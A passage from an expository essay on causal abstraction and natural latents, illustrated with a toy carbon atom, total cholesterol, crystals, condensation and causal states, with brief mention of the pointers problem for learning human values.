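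Strong abstraction also fails when high-level variables overlap. Beckers and Halpern take a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and count the black pixels in its upper half and in its left half. Both counts include the upper left quarter, so they can never differ by more than 2,500, and nobody can set them independently. Making the whole upper half black, for example, forces the left-half count to be at least 2,500. The same would happen in the toy model if a chemist used both D and the number of bonds N as separate variables, because she could not set D to 1 and N to 2.

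Constructive abstraction avoids this by computing each high-level variable from its own separate group of low-level variables. For example, if 99 voters in an election are divided into three groups of 33, the number of votes from each group can be a high-level variable, and no voter counts towards more than one. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice. They also conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some technical exceptions, but had not proved it.

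Their definition of constructive abstraction still includes the strong requirement, which D does not meet. Xia and Bareinboim use the same kind of grouping but consider only interventions on whole groups. The toy model can satisfy this version of the definition, with the four bonds as one group and each downstream response as its own group.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks constructive abstraction down into three operations. For the toy atom, they work as follows:

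- Marginalization removes variables that the high-level model does not need, such as the number of neutrons in the nucleus.
- Variable merge combines B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄ into a single variable with 16 values.
- Value merge combines those 16 values into two, D = 1 and D = 0.

Merging values is the risky step, because the values may have different effects.

### The abstract invariance condition

The abstract invariance condition requires low-level settings with the same high-level value to have the same downstream effects. If f_Y is the function that computes a downstream group of variables Y, the condition is that

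τ(x) = τ(x′) implies τ_Y(f_Y(x, u)) = τ_Y(f_Y(x′, u)) for every u,

where τ_Y is the part of the state map that translates Y. The effects only have to be the same after translation. Two diamonds may leave microscopically different scratches on a piece of glass, provided that the high-level model records only whether there is a scratch.

In the toy model, let the response "scratches" hold only when the atom has all four bonds. This response depends only on D, so it passes. It does not hold in any of the fifteen microstates with D = 0, so it makes no difference which of them an intervention produces.

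Now suppose the response is whether the atom conducts, and that it conducts only when it has exactly three bonds, as in graphite. (This is a simplification, since conduction is a property of a whole solid.) Four of the fifteen microstates with D = 0 have three bonds, so they conduct and the other eleven do not. The condition therefore fails, and do(D = 0) no longer has a definite effect. If we pick one of the fifteen microstates at random with equal probability, the atom conducts with probability 4/15, or about 0.27. If we instead start with a diamond atom, cutting one bond makes that probability 1, and cutting two makes it 0. More data would not settle which probability is right, because "make this atom something other than diamond" does not specify how to choose among the fifteen microstates.

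Splitting the fibre of fifteen microstates fixes this. Let T take three values, for four bonds, three bonds and fewer than three. Its fibres contain 1, 4 and 11 microstates, and both responses depend only on T. The number of bonds, N, would also work, so more than one summary meets the condition.

| Summary | Sizes of fibres | "Scratches" | "Conducts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 15 | Passes | Fails |
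| T | 1, 4, 11 | Passes | Passes |
| N | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | Passes | Passes |

The condition also explains why it is wrong to count the central atom of neopentane as diamond, because neopentane is a gas and does not behave like a hard solid. The toy model cannot represent this difference, since only one of its microstates has D = 1. A model that included the neighbours' own bonds would have many microstates with D = 1, and their effects would differ. A chemist could use the condition to find the mistake without consulting her intuitions about the word "diamond".

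However, whether a summary passes depends on which effects the model includes. If some further response depended on which of the four bonds was missing, T would fail and the fibre of four would need splitting as well. With enough such responses, every microstate would end up in its own fibre, and the summary would simplify nothing. The abstraction view therefore relies on the empirical fact that most microscopic differences don't affect most of the things people care about. Statistical physics explains why this is so for gases, but Rubenstein and colleagues note that in many other cases there is little theory to show whether a high-level description is justified.

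### Total cholesterol

Medical researchers made a mistake of this kind with total cholesterol, according to Rubenstein and colleagues, who take the example from Spirtes and Scheines (2004). Researchers once thought total cholesterol in the blood was an important variable in the risk of heart disease, and they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less.

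Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). On the standard account, LDL increases the risk of heart disease and HDL reduces it. Suppose one diet raises a patient's LDL by 20 units and another raises her HDL by 20 units. Both diets raise her total cholesterol by 20 units, but they have opposite effects on her risk of heart disease. Experiments that raise total cholesterol could therefore give conflicting results without any error, because the same description covers different low-level interventions.

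Spirtes and Scheines called these ambiguous manipulations. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that they arise when a high-level model is not an exact transformation of the low-level one. As with the toy atom, the remedy for cholesterol is to use finer variables, in this case LDL and HDL separately. Total cholesterol would be ambiguous even if HDL had no effect on the heart, because one diet would increase the risk and the other would not.

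Total cholesterol is probably the best evidence that the abstract invariance condition matters outside mathematics. It seemed to have everything a causal variable needs, because it was easy to measure and doctors could change it by experiment, but it didn't meet the invariance condition.

### Allowing for some error

One objection is that hardly any real concept meets these conditions exactly, so the theory would apply to almost nothing in science if only exact abstractions counted. For example, real gases depart from the ideal gas law, and real diamonds contain impurities and have surface atoms with fewer neighbours than the atoms inside.

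Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, accept the objection and measure the size of the error. Their main example is El Niño, a recurring climate pattern in the Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had learned a high-level model, with one variable for wind and one for temperature, from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to what people usually call El Niño. The model's predictions about the effects of wind were informative but did not match the low-level outcomes perfectly.

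The measurement reuses the two routes from exact transformations. For each low-level intervention and background condition, follow both routes and measure the distance between the high-level states they lead to. The largest of these distances is the error of the abstraction:

error = max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))),

with the background translation τ_U chosen to make the error as small as possible. If the error is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α. An error of zero is the same as an exact τ-abstraction.

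The worst case is often too pessimistic. As Beckers and colleagues point out, someone could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody who turns up a thermostat intends this, and a heater with a fan is very unlikely to produce it. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. The error for a high-level intervention is then an average over these ways and over the background conditions.

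This makes a large difference for the response "conducts". Suppose a high-level model predicts that an atom with D = 0 never conducts, and a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. The worst-case error is 1, because the atom conducts in four of the fifteen microstates with D = 0. If all fifteen are equally likely, the average error for do(D = 0) is 4/15. If people always set D to 0 by cutting one bond of a diamond atom, the average error is 1. A model that predicts such an atom always conducts would have average errors of 11/15 and 0 in these two cases, so which model has the lower average error depends on how people intervene.

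Approximate abstraction has other drawbacks. Beckers and colleagues deliberately let the modeller choose the distance, because researchers who study the same data may care about different variables. A modeller can therefore ignore any error in a variable by giving it no weight. Small errors can also grow between levels. A low-level model that gets one of the atom's four bonds wrong may be completely wrong about D.

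An average error is also least informative about unusual interventions. This is a serious weakness for the diamond maximiser, which would search an enormous range of actions for the one that produced the most diamond. A concept that works for everything jewellers and chemists normally do could still fail for the action the maximiser chose, much as "70°F" fails for a room with one superheated corner.

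For constructive state maps, the error can also be attributed entirely to a change in the low-level equations. Beckers and colleagues prove that the high-level model is always an exact abstraction of some low-level model with the same variables but different equations. To get the ideal gas law, for example, a physicist first pretends that particles collide without friction, and then replaces their energies with a temperature. All the inaccuracy comes from the first step. This explanation is helpful if the altered equations are close to the real ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are.

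### Turning lost information into noise

Xia and Bareinboim argue that the abstract invariance condition is hard to check in practice and probably fails whenever somebody compresses data without thinking about it. They therefore keep the coarse variable and treat the missing information as noise, calling the result a projected abstraction.

In their insurance example, plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, so an analyst may want to replace the three plans with a variable whose values are "cheap" and "expensive". But claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plan 1 and only 0.1 under plan 2, so giving a customer a cheap plan is ambiguous in the same way as raising total cholesterol. The projected abstraction resolves the ambiguity in three steps.

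1. Add a hidden variable to the high-level model that records which cheap plan the customer has.
2. Give this variable the probabilities that the plans already have among each company's cheap customers. Company 1 offers plan 1 with probability 0.4 and plan 2 with probability 0.1, so 80 per cent of its cheap plans are plan 1. For company 2 the figure is 20 per cent.
3. Calculate the chance of a successful claim from the cheap or expensive label and the hidden variable together.

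The probability that a cheap plan leads to a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 with company 1 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 with company 2. Setting the high-level variable to "cheap" now draws a plan at random from the company's usual mixture instead of setting the plan to a fixed value.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that this construction gives a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on every high-level question, including questions about interventions and about what would have happened if things had been different. The agreement is exact, unlike that of an approximate abstraction, but partly because the construction changes what the questions mean. "What happens if this customer gets a cheap plan?" now means "What happens if she gets one of the cheap plans that her company usually sells?" For somebody who knows that the plan is plan 2, the right answer is 0.1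 instead.

The usual mixture is also only one choice. In the toy model, the mixture could weight the fifteen microstates with D = 0 equally, so that do(D = 0) makes the atom conduct with probability 4/15. In a graphite mine, where most carbon atoms have three bonds, the probability would be close to 1. The high-level model is then accurate only where the mixture is the same, so it loses one of the main advantages of an abstraction.

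Projected abstractions can also need extra causal arrows. In the low-level model, the company affects claims only through the plan, so once the plan is known, the company makes no difference. In the high-level model, the company still matters even when the plan is known to be cheap, as the difference between 0.74 and 0.26 shows. The high-level graph therefore needs an arrow directly from the company to the claim's success. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding every such arrow a model needs.

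An experiment tested the importance of the additional arrow on pictures of handwritten digits in different colours. The digit affected the picture, and the picture determined a label for its colour. The abstraction reduced each picture to whether its shade was light or dark. A neural network without the additional arrow could not learn the right answer however much data it had. With the arrow, the network's error fell as the data increased and was lower than that of a network that used the full pictures.

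In another test, colour depended on the digit in the original data, so that zeros were red and fives were cyan. The researchers asked for pictures of zeros, which should be red, pictures in which an intervention had set the digit to zero, which should come in every colour, and pictures of what the fives would have looked like as zeros, which should be cyan. An earlier method gave reasonable pictures when it summarised each image with 16 numbers, but failed when it had only one bit. The projected method succeeded even with one bit.

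This compression is impressive, but one bit cannot hold a whole picture, so the method fills in the remaining detail by sampling from what it has learned about pictures with the same summary. It can therefore produce a typical picture of a zero, but it cannot recover the details of a particular one. Likewise, a chemist with a projected model of the toy atom would know how often atoms conduct when they stop being diamond, but she would need to know the bonds to predict what happens when she cuts one.

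## The case that concepts are summaries that different modellers would both find

The abstract invariance condition allows either T or N as a summary of the toy atom, so two chemists could use different ones and predict equally well. But people who have never met seem to divide up the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples. A baby could hardly do this unless she had already picked out most of the things that a word might refer to.

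As Wentworth states it, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise whatever information in one part of the world is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of mind converge on approximately the same summaries. On this view, anyone who modelled our world well would end up with a variable for diamond, whatever they called it.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised an old reason to doubt that different modellers would find the same concepts. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have quite different internal structures, like the two stories about how the toy atom got its bonds. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask a narrower question. If two modellers, Alice and Bob, agree on their predictions, when can Alice be sure that her latent variable is a function of whichever latent variable Bob uses?

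### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob must first agree on how to split their observations into parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of space or two periods of time. They also agree on the probability of each combination of observations.

A latent Λ mediates between the parts if it accounts for everything they have in common, so that they are independent given Λ:

X₁ ⫫ X₂ | Λ, which means P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

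For example, the early rolls of a die with unknown bias help predict the later ones. Once the bias is known, the early rolls no longer improve the prediction, so the bias mediates between the early and late rolls. Alice's latent and Bob's latent must both meet this condition.

Λ is redundant if each part is enough on its own to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Any small patch of a bicycle in a photograph shows the bicycle's colour, so the colour is roughly redundant across patches. If Λ is the colour and Xⱼ is patch j, redundancy is the conditional independence Λ ⫫ Λ | Xⱼ for each j. A variable is independent of itself only when no uncertainty about it remains, so the formula means that Xⱼ determines Λ.

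A natural latent is a variable that both mediates between the parts of a system and is redundant over them. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since the complete microstate mediates between any parts and a constant is redundant over them. Temperature comes close to meeting both in a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing about the particles in one chunk by studying those in a distant one.

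### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. The exact version of the argument is short:

1. Alice can compute her latent from X₁ or from X₂, and the two answers always agree.
2. Fix any value of Bob's latent. Because his latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are Alice's two answers.
3. Independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, since otherwise they would sometimes differ by chance.
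4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with only one value of Alice's.

A natural latent therefore contains the least information of any variable that mediates between the parts, and the most of any variable that is redundant across them. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same parts, each latent is a function of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates because knowing X₁ leaves no uncertainty about X₁ for X₂ to reduce. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. This proof has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. As a commenter on their work pointed out, she could otherwise use a constant, which is a function of any latent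 Bob might choose.

### Two pieces of a crystal

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that the two parts still share once a modeller takes the latent into account. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after observing one part, H(Λ | Xⱼ), for whichever part leaves more. The uncertainty about Alice's latent Λ_A for someone who knows Bob's latent Λ_B is then at most

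H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in Bob's mediation and ε_red the error in Alice's redundancy. The redundancy error counts twice because the argument uses it once for each part.

Suppose a crystal has one of two structures with equal probability, and a bit S records which. Someone saws the crystal in two. Measuring one atom and its surroundings gives the wrong structure with probability 0.1, and the errors are independent. S then mediates perfectly between the pieces.

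Measuring a single atom gives the wrong value of S with probability 0.1. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of the measurements are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. For nine atoms, the probability is about 0.0009. The table also shows how much of the initial one bit of uncertainty about S remains after measuring one piece, and how much could remain for someone who knew only Bob's latent, provided that it mediates exactly.

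| Atoms measured in each piece | Chance that the majority is wrong | Uncertainty about S after one piece | Most that could remain given Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 0.938 bits |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.138 bits | 0.275 bits |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0046 bits | 0.0092 bits |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing when each piece has one atom, but when each has nine, any latent that Bob could use to explain what the pieces have in common must reveal S almost completely. A visible crystal contains far more than nine atoms, so its structure is an excellent natural latent if the mistakes are independent. If a single fault could corrupt every measurement in a piece, extra atoms would help much less.

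This is also why Wentworth and Lorell prefer a few large parts to many small ones. They treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 because the error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. Their worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether the median is heads or tails, then repeats the process. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

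### A latent variable that is nearly a function of its parts

The structure bit S fits both formulas for a concept. It is a latent in Alice's generative model, which samples S and then generates the atoms, as in x = g(z). Either piece of the crystal nearly determines S, so S is also a summary of the atoms, as in z = τ(x). A modeller can describe a natural latent in either way.

The redundancy condition partly answers an old complaint about latent variables. In 1984 the statistician Brian Everitt, quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), objected that researchers name their factors and then treat them as real things beyond the measurements. He insisted that latent variables contain nothing more than the observed variables do. The condition makes this a requirement, since a variable that went beyond the observations would fail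 it.

Many good summaries also fail this condition. In the toy model with independent bonds, one bond gives little information about D. Observing B₁ reduces the uncertainty about D from 0.337 bits to an average of 0.272 bits. D doesn't quite mediate between the bonds either. If D = 0, bond 1 is present with probability 7/15 (about 0.47), but learning that bond 2 is present lowers this to 3/7 (about 0.43). Diamondhood is therefore not a natural latent over the bonds of a single atom, although it can be one over the pieces of a crystal. The natural-latent view suits diamond as a material better than it suits Arbital's definition, which counts atoms one at a time.

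### The pointers problem

Wentworth had earlier described a problem that a translation guarantee might help with. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. He would prefer the same world without it, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank the two about equally.

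He claims that what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models of the world. He cares about the genocide itself, and the pictures are only evidence about it. Aiming at his estimate of the variable would not help, because he wants there to be no genocide, rather than to believe that there is none.

Latent variables in one agent's model are hard for another agent to pursue as goals. A person may never have estimated the variable she cares about, and her observations may not determine its value. Her model may also be wrong in ways that leave the variable with no counterpart in the AI's model or in the physical world.

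Natural latents help with the missing counterpart. The four-step argument needed redundancy only from Alice and mediation only from Bob. If a human's variable is redundant over two parts of the world, and the AI's latents mediate between those parts, the human's variable is a function of the AI's latents as long as the human and the AI agree on predictions. A commenter who drew this conclusion from Wentworth and Lorell added the serious reservation that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. The genocide is one of them if the pictures are the only observations. It might be redundant over a wider range of evidence, such as graves, records and survivors, but then the human and the AI would have to agree on their predictions about all of that. The theorem also shows only that the function exists, so somebody would still have to find it.

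### Condensation and several concepts at once

Bob's latent may determine Alice's without containing a separate variable for it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a photograph of a stone under a lamp, and each half reveals both the stone's diamond content and the lamp's colour. These two variables together are a natural latent. The pair "diamond plus lamp" and "diamond minus lamp" carries the same information, so it is also a natural latent. If Bob's latent is this second pair, he can compute the diamond content from it, but he may not have a concept of diamond.

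Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from a 2025 paper, deals with many parts and many latents at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions at a time, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. If the questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags.

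In the formal version, the questions are given variables X₁ to Xₙ, and the notebooks are latents. Y_A is the latent that contributes to exactly the givens in the set A, and the latents that contribute to a given must together determine it. For any set B of givens, the conditioned score is

score(B) = the sum of H(Y_A | all latents that contribute to everything in A and more), over every A that overlaps B.

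The score can never be less than H(X_B), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every B. According to Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation*, this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Each given determines every latent that contributes to it.
- The latents form a network of conditional independences in which the parents of each latent are the ones that contribute to everything it does and more.

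Condensation extends redundancy and mediation to overlapping groups of parts. For example, three photographs might show a diamond under a lamp, the same diamond in daylight, and the lamp shining on a white wall. Information about the diamond contributes to the first two, and the lamp's colour contributes to the first and third. A variable that combines the diamond and the lamp cannot replace either separate variable, because neither the daylight picture nor the picture of the wall determines the combination. If the diamond and the lamp are independent, any other perfect condensation of the photographs must also have a separate variable for the diamond.

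Gillen and Chiang compare several models of 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model generates the points in sequence, each from all the earlier ones. It scores well on some sets of points but very badly on others, because a question about a late point also involves all the points before it. Another model generates all the points from a single vector of random numbers and scores well only on questions about all the points. A model with separate latents for the groups, the cluster centres and the shape of the clusters scores well on most sets. Its scores are not perfect, because one point does not exactly determine the centre of its cluster.

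Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same givens must match. For every set A of givens, Y_A and the latents that contribute to everything in A and more are, taken together, a function of the corresponding latents in the other condensation. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is a special case, because one can build a condensation from any natural latent by letting it contribute to every part and giving each part a latent for its remaining detail.

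Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. One counterexample is two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no latent can hold information shared by a pair. But the three together contain only two bits, while three separate latents would need three. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) therefore uses a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation, where revealing a latent takes a sufficiently large group of givens. In one of his examples, each given is the sum of rolls of a few biased dice, and the latents are the biases.

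Even this standard is too strict for some important systems. In a random walk, one modeller might track the walker's position at certain times and another at slightly different times. Each position in one model is then nearly a function of a few positions in the other, but Eisenstat doesn't expect a one-to-one match. He expects similar difficulties in a magnet near its critical temperature, where patterns of every size occur at once and no size stands out. For such systems, different modellers may agree on a group of concepts but not on how to divide it.

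Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory "too objective" because it suggests a universally correct way to represent things, whereas Eisenstat only wants to explain what different agents have in common. But Demski also notes that the mathematics of condensation picks out a correct set of latents whenever its conditions hold.

### Causal states

An older theory from physics picks out a unique summary under much weaker conditions. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study processes that unfold over time and group together all the pasts that make no difference to the future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if and only if

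P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

Causal states are provably unique and the smallest representation that still predicts as accurately as possible. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of the causal states, and mentions that researchers have applied the method to fluctuations in the earth's magnetic field. The theory also works when the parts are not periods of time. For example, *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies it to rows of magnetic spins.

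A causal state mediates between past and future, and the past determines it. Unlike a natural latent, it need not be determined by the future as well. Suppose each symbol in a signal of zeros and ones repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Only the latest symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. Someone who sees only the future can guess the state from the next symbol, but will be wrong one time in ten, and seeing later symbols does not improve the guess.

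This signal has no exact natural latent between past and future. Such a latent would have to be a function of the past that always matched some function of the future. Because any finite sequence can follow any other, only a constant meets this condition, and a constant does not mediate between this signal's past and future.

| | Natural latent | Perfect condensation | Causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
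| What it divides | Two or more parts | Several givens, with a possible latent for every group of them | Past and future |
| Independence | The parts are independent given the latent | The latents form a network with the broader ones as parents | Past and future are independent given the state |
| Recovery | Every part determines the latent | Every given determines all the latents that contribute to it | The past determines the state |
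| What must agree with it | Any latent that mediates determines it | Any other perfect condensation matches it | Any equally good predictor computed from the past determines it |

Causal states therefore exist for many more processes, but with a weaker guarantee. Bob will have Alice's states if he also computes his variable from the past. If he uses the next symbol instead, his latent still mediates, but he cannot reconstruct her state from it with certainty.

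### Choosing the parts

All these theories start from a division into parts, and different divisions give different concepts. If Alice cuts a single stone into pieces, the natural latent is the structure of that stone, but if the parts are many separate diamonds, it would be the general properties of diamonds. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. A poor division can also hide a good concept. If one piece of the crystal contains only one atom, that piece leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about S, however large the other piece is.

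Wentworth and Lorell reply that Alice and Bob only need to agree on some division, and that people who want to communicate can look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and name those latents. This also partly answers the worry that natural latents may not exist, since people do not need a word for every possible variable. But the reply depends on cooperation, so it is less useful to someone trying to interpret a mind that divides its observations differently and cannot or will not explain how.

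The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also hard to meet. The theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it can fail when Alice and Bob disagree slightly about the observations. They say that a version based on Solomonoff induction, which weighs computable hypotheses by the length of their programs, avoids the problem. If an AI predicted the world much better than people do, the theorem would at best apply where their predictions still matched.

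Another gap concerns variables that no single part can determine exactly. Two long batches of coin flips give nearly the same information about the coin's bias, but neither determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser form of redundancy, which only requires the parts to give the same information about the latent. They later thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent exists in this looser sense, one also exists in the strict sense. They have since reported a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem remains open.

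As evidence that minds converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks whose parts researchers can graft together, and research suggesting that different networks arrive at similar internal representations. This does not quite support the theory either, because networks trained on the same kinds of photographs and text could resemble one another for that reason alone. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes consistency across training runs from alignment with an unobserved ground truth. Natural latents are about consistency, so Alice and Bob can share a variable that is not one of the factors that generated their data.

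Two modellers can also share a variable but disagree about the effects of an intervention, because the conditions for a natural latent concern only probabilities. Suppose Alice thinks both pieces of the crystal got their structure from the environment in which they grew, while Bob thinks one piece grew first and acted as a template for the other. Their models can give the same probabilities to every set of measurements, and S is the same natural latent in both. But if someone had altered the first piece before the second grew, Bob would expect the second to change and Alice would not.

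## The case that the choice of abstraction depends on purpose

Natural latents depend on a division of the world into parts, and the abstract invariance condition depends on a list of effects, so someone has to choose the parts or the effects before either can identify a concept. On the purpose view, that choice depends on what people want to predict, explain or do, and facts about carbon alone can't determine it.

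In the toy model of the carbon atom, a modeller who cares only about whether the atom scratches must give the all-bonded microstate its own fibre, but she can group the other fifteen microstates however she likes. This gives her 1,382,958,545 groupings that meet the condition. If she also cares about conduction, she must keep the four microstates with three bonds apart from the eleven with fewer, which leaves 10,178,550 groupings. Each list of effects has a single coarsest summary that works, D for the first list and T for the second, but the atom does not determine which list to use.

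### Woodward's criteria for good variables

In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward treated the choice of variables as a question of means and ends. He took causal explanation as the end and asked which variables serve it best. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists his seven criteria. In simplified form, a researcher should look for variables such that:

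1. it is clear what would happen if somebody intervened on them;
2. interventions on them have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
3. people could, at least in principle, set each one independently of the others;
4. each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect (the causal Markov condition);
5. the relations between them are as close to deterministic as possible;
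6. those relations stay the same when background conditions change;
7. the resulting graph represents the causal dependencies accurately.

These criteria rule out many choices of variables. Total cholesterol fails the second, and a model that includes both D and the number of bonds N fails the third. But the second criterion refers to variables "of interest", so whether D meets it depends on whether the chemist cares about conduction.

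Woodward doesn't think this makes causal claims a matter of taste. He has in mind broad aims, such as explanation or prediction, and once a researcher has chosen one, the system determines which variables serve it. A chemist who tries to explain conduction with D has made a mistake, even if she likes D. This is the most defensible version of the purpose view, because only the aim is up to the researcher.

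Other philosophers doubt that the criteria can achieve even this much. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that intervention-based theories of explanation constrain variables too little, so they either give no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favour them too strongly. Rice objects that many scientific models have aims other than causal explanation. He thinks the choice of variables depends first on which measurements, data and mathematical techniques scientists have, so a variable in a successful model is at best the most natural of those they could have used. If he is right, two laboratories might agree on a concept partly because they have the same instruments.

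### Two particles and two mixtures

Even a modeller who keeps all the information has to choose how to describe it. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, imagines two particles on a line, at positions P₁ and P₂, which stay where they are unless somebody moves them. Another way to describe them is with two mixtures:

M₁ = 2P₁ + P₂ and M₂ = P₁ + 2P₂.

The two mixtures together determine both positions. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that M₁ = 7 and M₂ = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes the mixtures to 3 and 6, so an intervention on one position affects both mixtures. If the particles start at 2 and 3 again, setting M₁ to 4 while keeping M₂ at 8 puts them at 0 and 4, so an intervention on one mixture moves both particles.

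Spirtes accepts that the positions may be the real variables in the particle example, since the particles are in different places and changing one mixture alone would require moving both at the same instant by exactly the right amounts. But he denies that this reasoning helps in general. Inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate regions of space, and neither do intelligence and personality. People also usually don't know which variable an action changes. One drug might change only LDL cholesterol, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged.

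Spirtes does find a practical difference between the descriptions. If the positions are independent and have equal variance, the mixtures have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other. He argues that they have no hidden common cause either, because the mixtures only redescribe the positions and so are not caused by them. In another example, one variable causes a second, but their mixtures each depend on the other in a loop. Spirtes knew of no method that could reliably infer graphs with both loops and unexplained correlations, even with unlimited data. He therefore considers variables "right" if they make causal inference easy.

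Leaving out a variable makes the problem worse. Let A and B be two unrelated switches, and let C indicate whether they are in different positions. Flipping either switch while leaving the other alone changes C. Neither way is more natural, and a randomised experiment on C would not reveal that there are two ways to change it.

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows that any one-to-one redescription of a system's variables gives an exact transformation, if the allowed interventions change accordingly. In one example, a circuit with four inputs checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then compares the results. A second circuit also checks the first two inputs, but computes the final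 answer directly from all four. Each state of the second circuit translates into one state of the first, so the same device could count as computing its answer from the two checks or directly from the four inputs.

### A fluid as particles or as densities

Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* uses the example of a fluid made of many small particles that affect one another only when they collide. One description of the fluid gives the position and momentum of every particle, and another gives the density of mass and momentum at every point. The two contain the same information, except that the second doesn't identify individual particles, which makes no difference if the particles are identical.

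Their causal structures are very different. In the particle description, any two particles might collide, so a model of 1,000 particles has to allow for 499,500 pairs. In the density description, what happens at a place depends directly only on conditions nearby. An engineer calculating the force on a wing would probably use densities, while someone predicting where a drop of dye will end up might prefer to follow particles.

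Wentworth originally offered the fluid as a counterexample to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive. He argued that the usual equations of fluid flow group the densities neatly but can't group the particles in a fixed way, because particles move between regions. A later comment on the article, apparently by Wentworth, withdraws the counterexample because the step from particles to fluid is not a τ-abstraction, and suggests a more artificial counterexample. The two descriptions of the fluid still differ in causal structure, even if they don't refute the conjecture.

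### Paradoxical confounding

Purpose also affects whether two macrovariables seem to have a hidden common cause. When they do, they are confounded, and observing one gives a different prediction about the other than setting it would. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023) show that adding variables together can create or remove confounding, depending on how people intervene.

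In an invented example, a tea shop sells tea for £1 and cake for £3. On quiet days it sells five of each, for a total of 10 items and £20. On busy days it sells ten of each, for a total of 20 items and £40. There is no hidden common cause, because the numbers of teas and cakes fully determine the revenue.

The owner notices that the shop makes £40 on days when it sells 20 items, and tells the staff to sell 20 items every day. If they sell 20 teas, the shop makes £20, and if they sell 20 cakes, it makes £60. The owner might conclude that busy days have some other feature that affects revenue. But if the staff sell ten of each, the shop makes £40, and the apparent confounding disappears.

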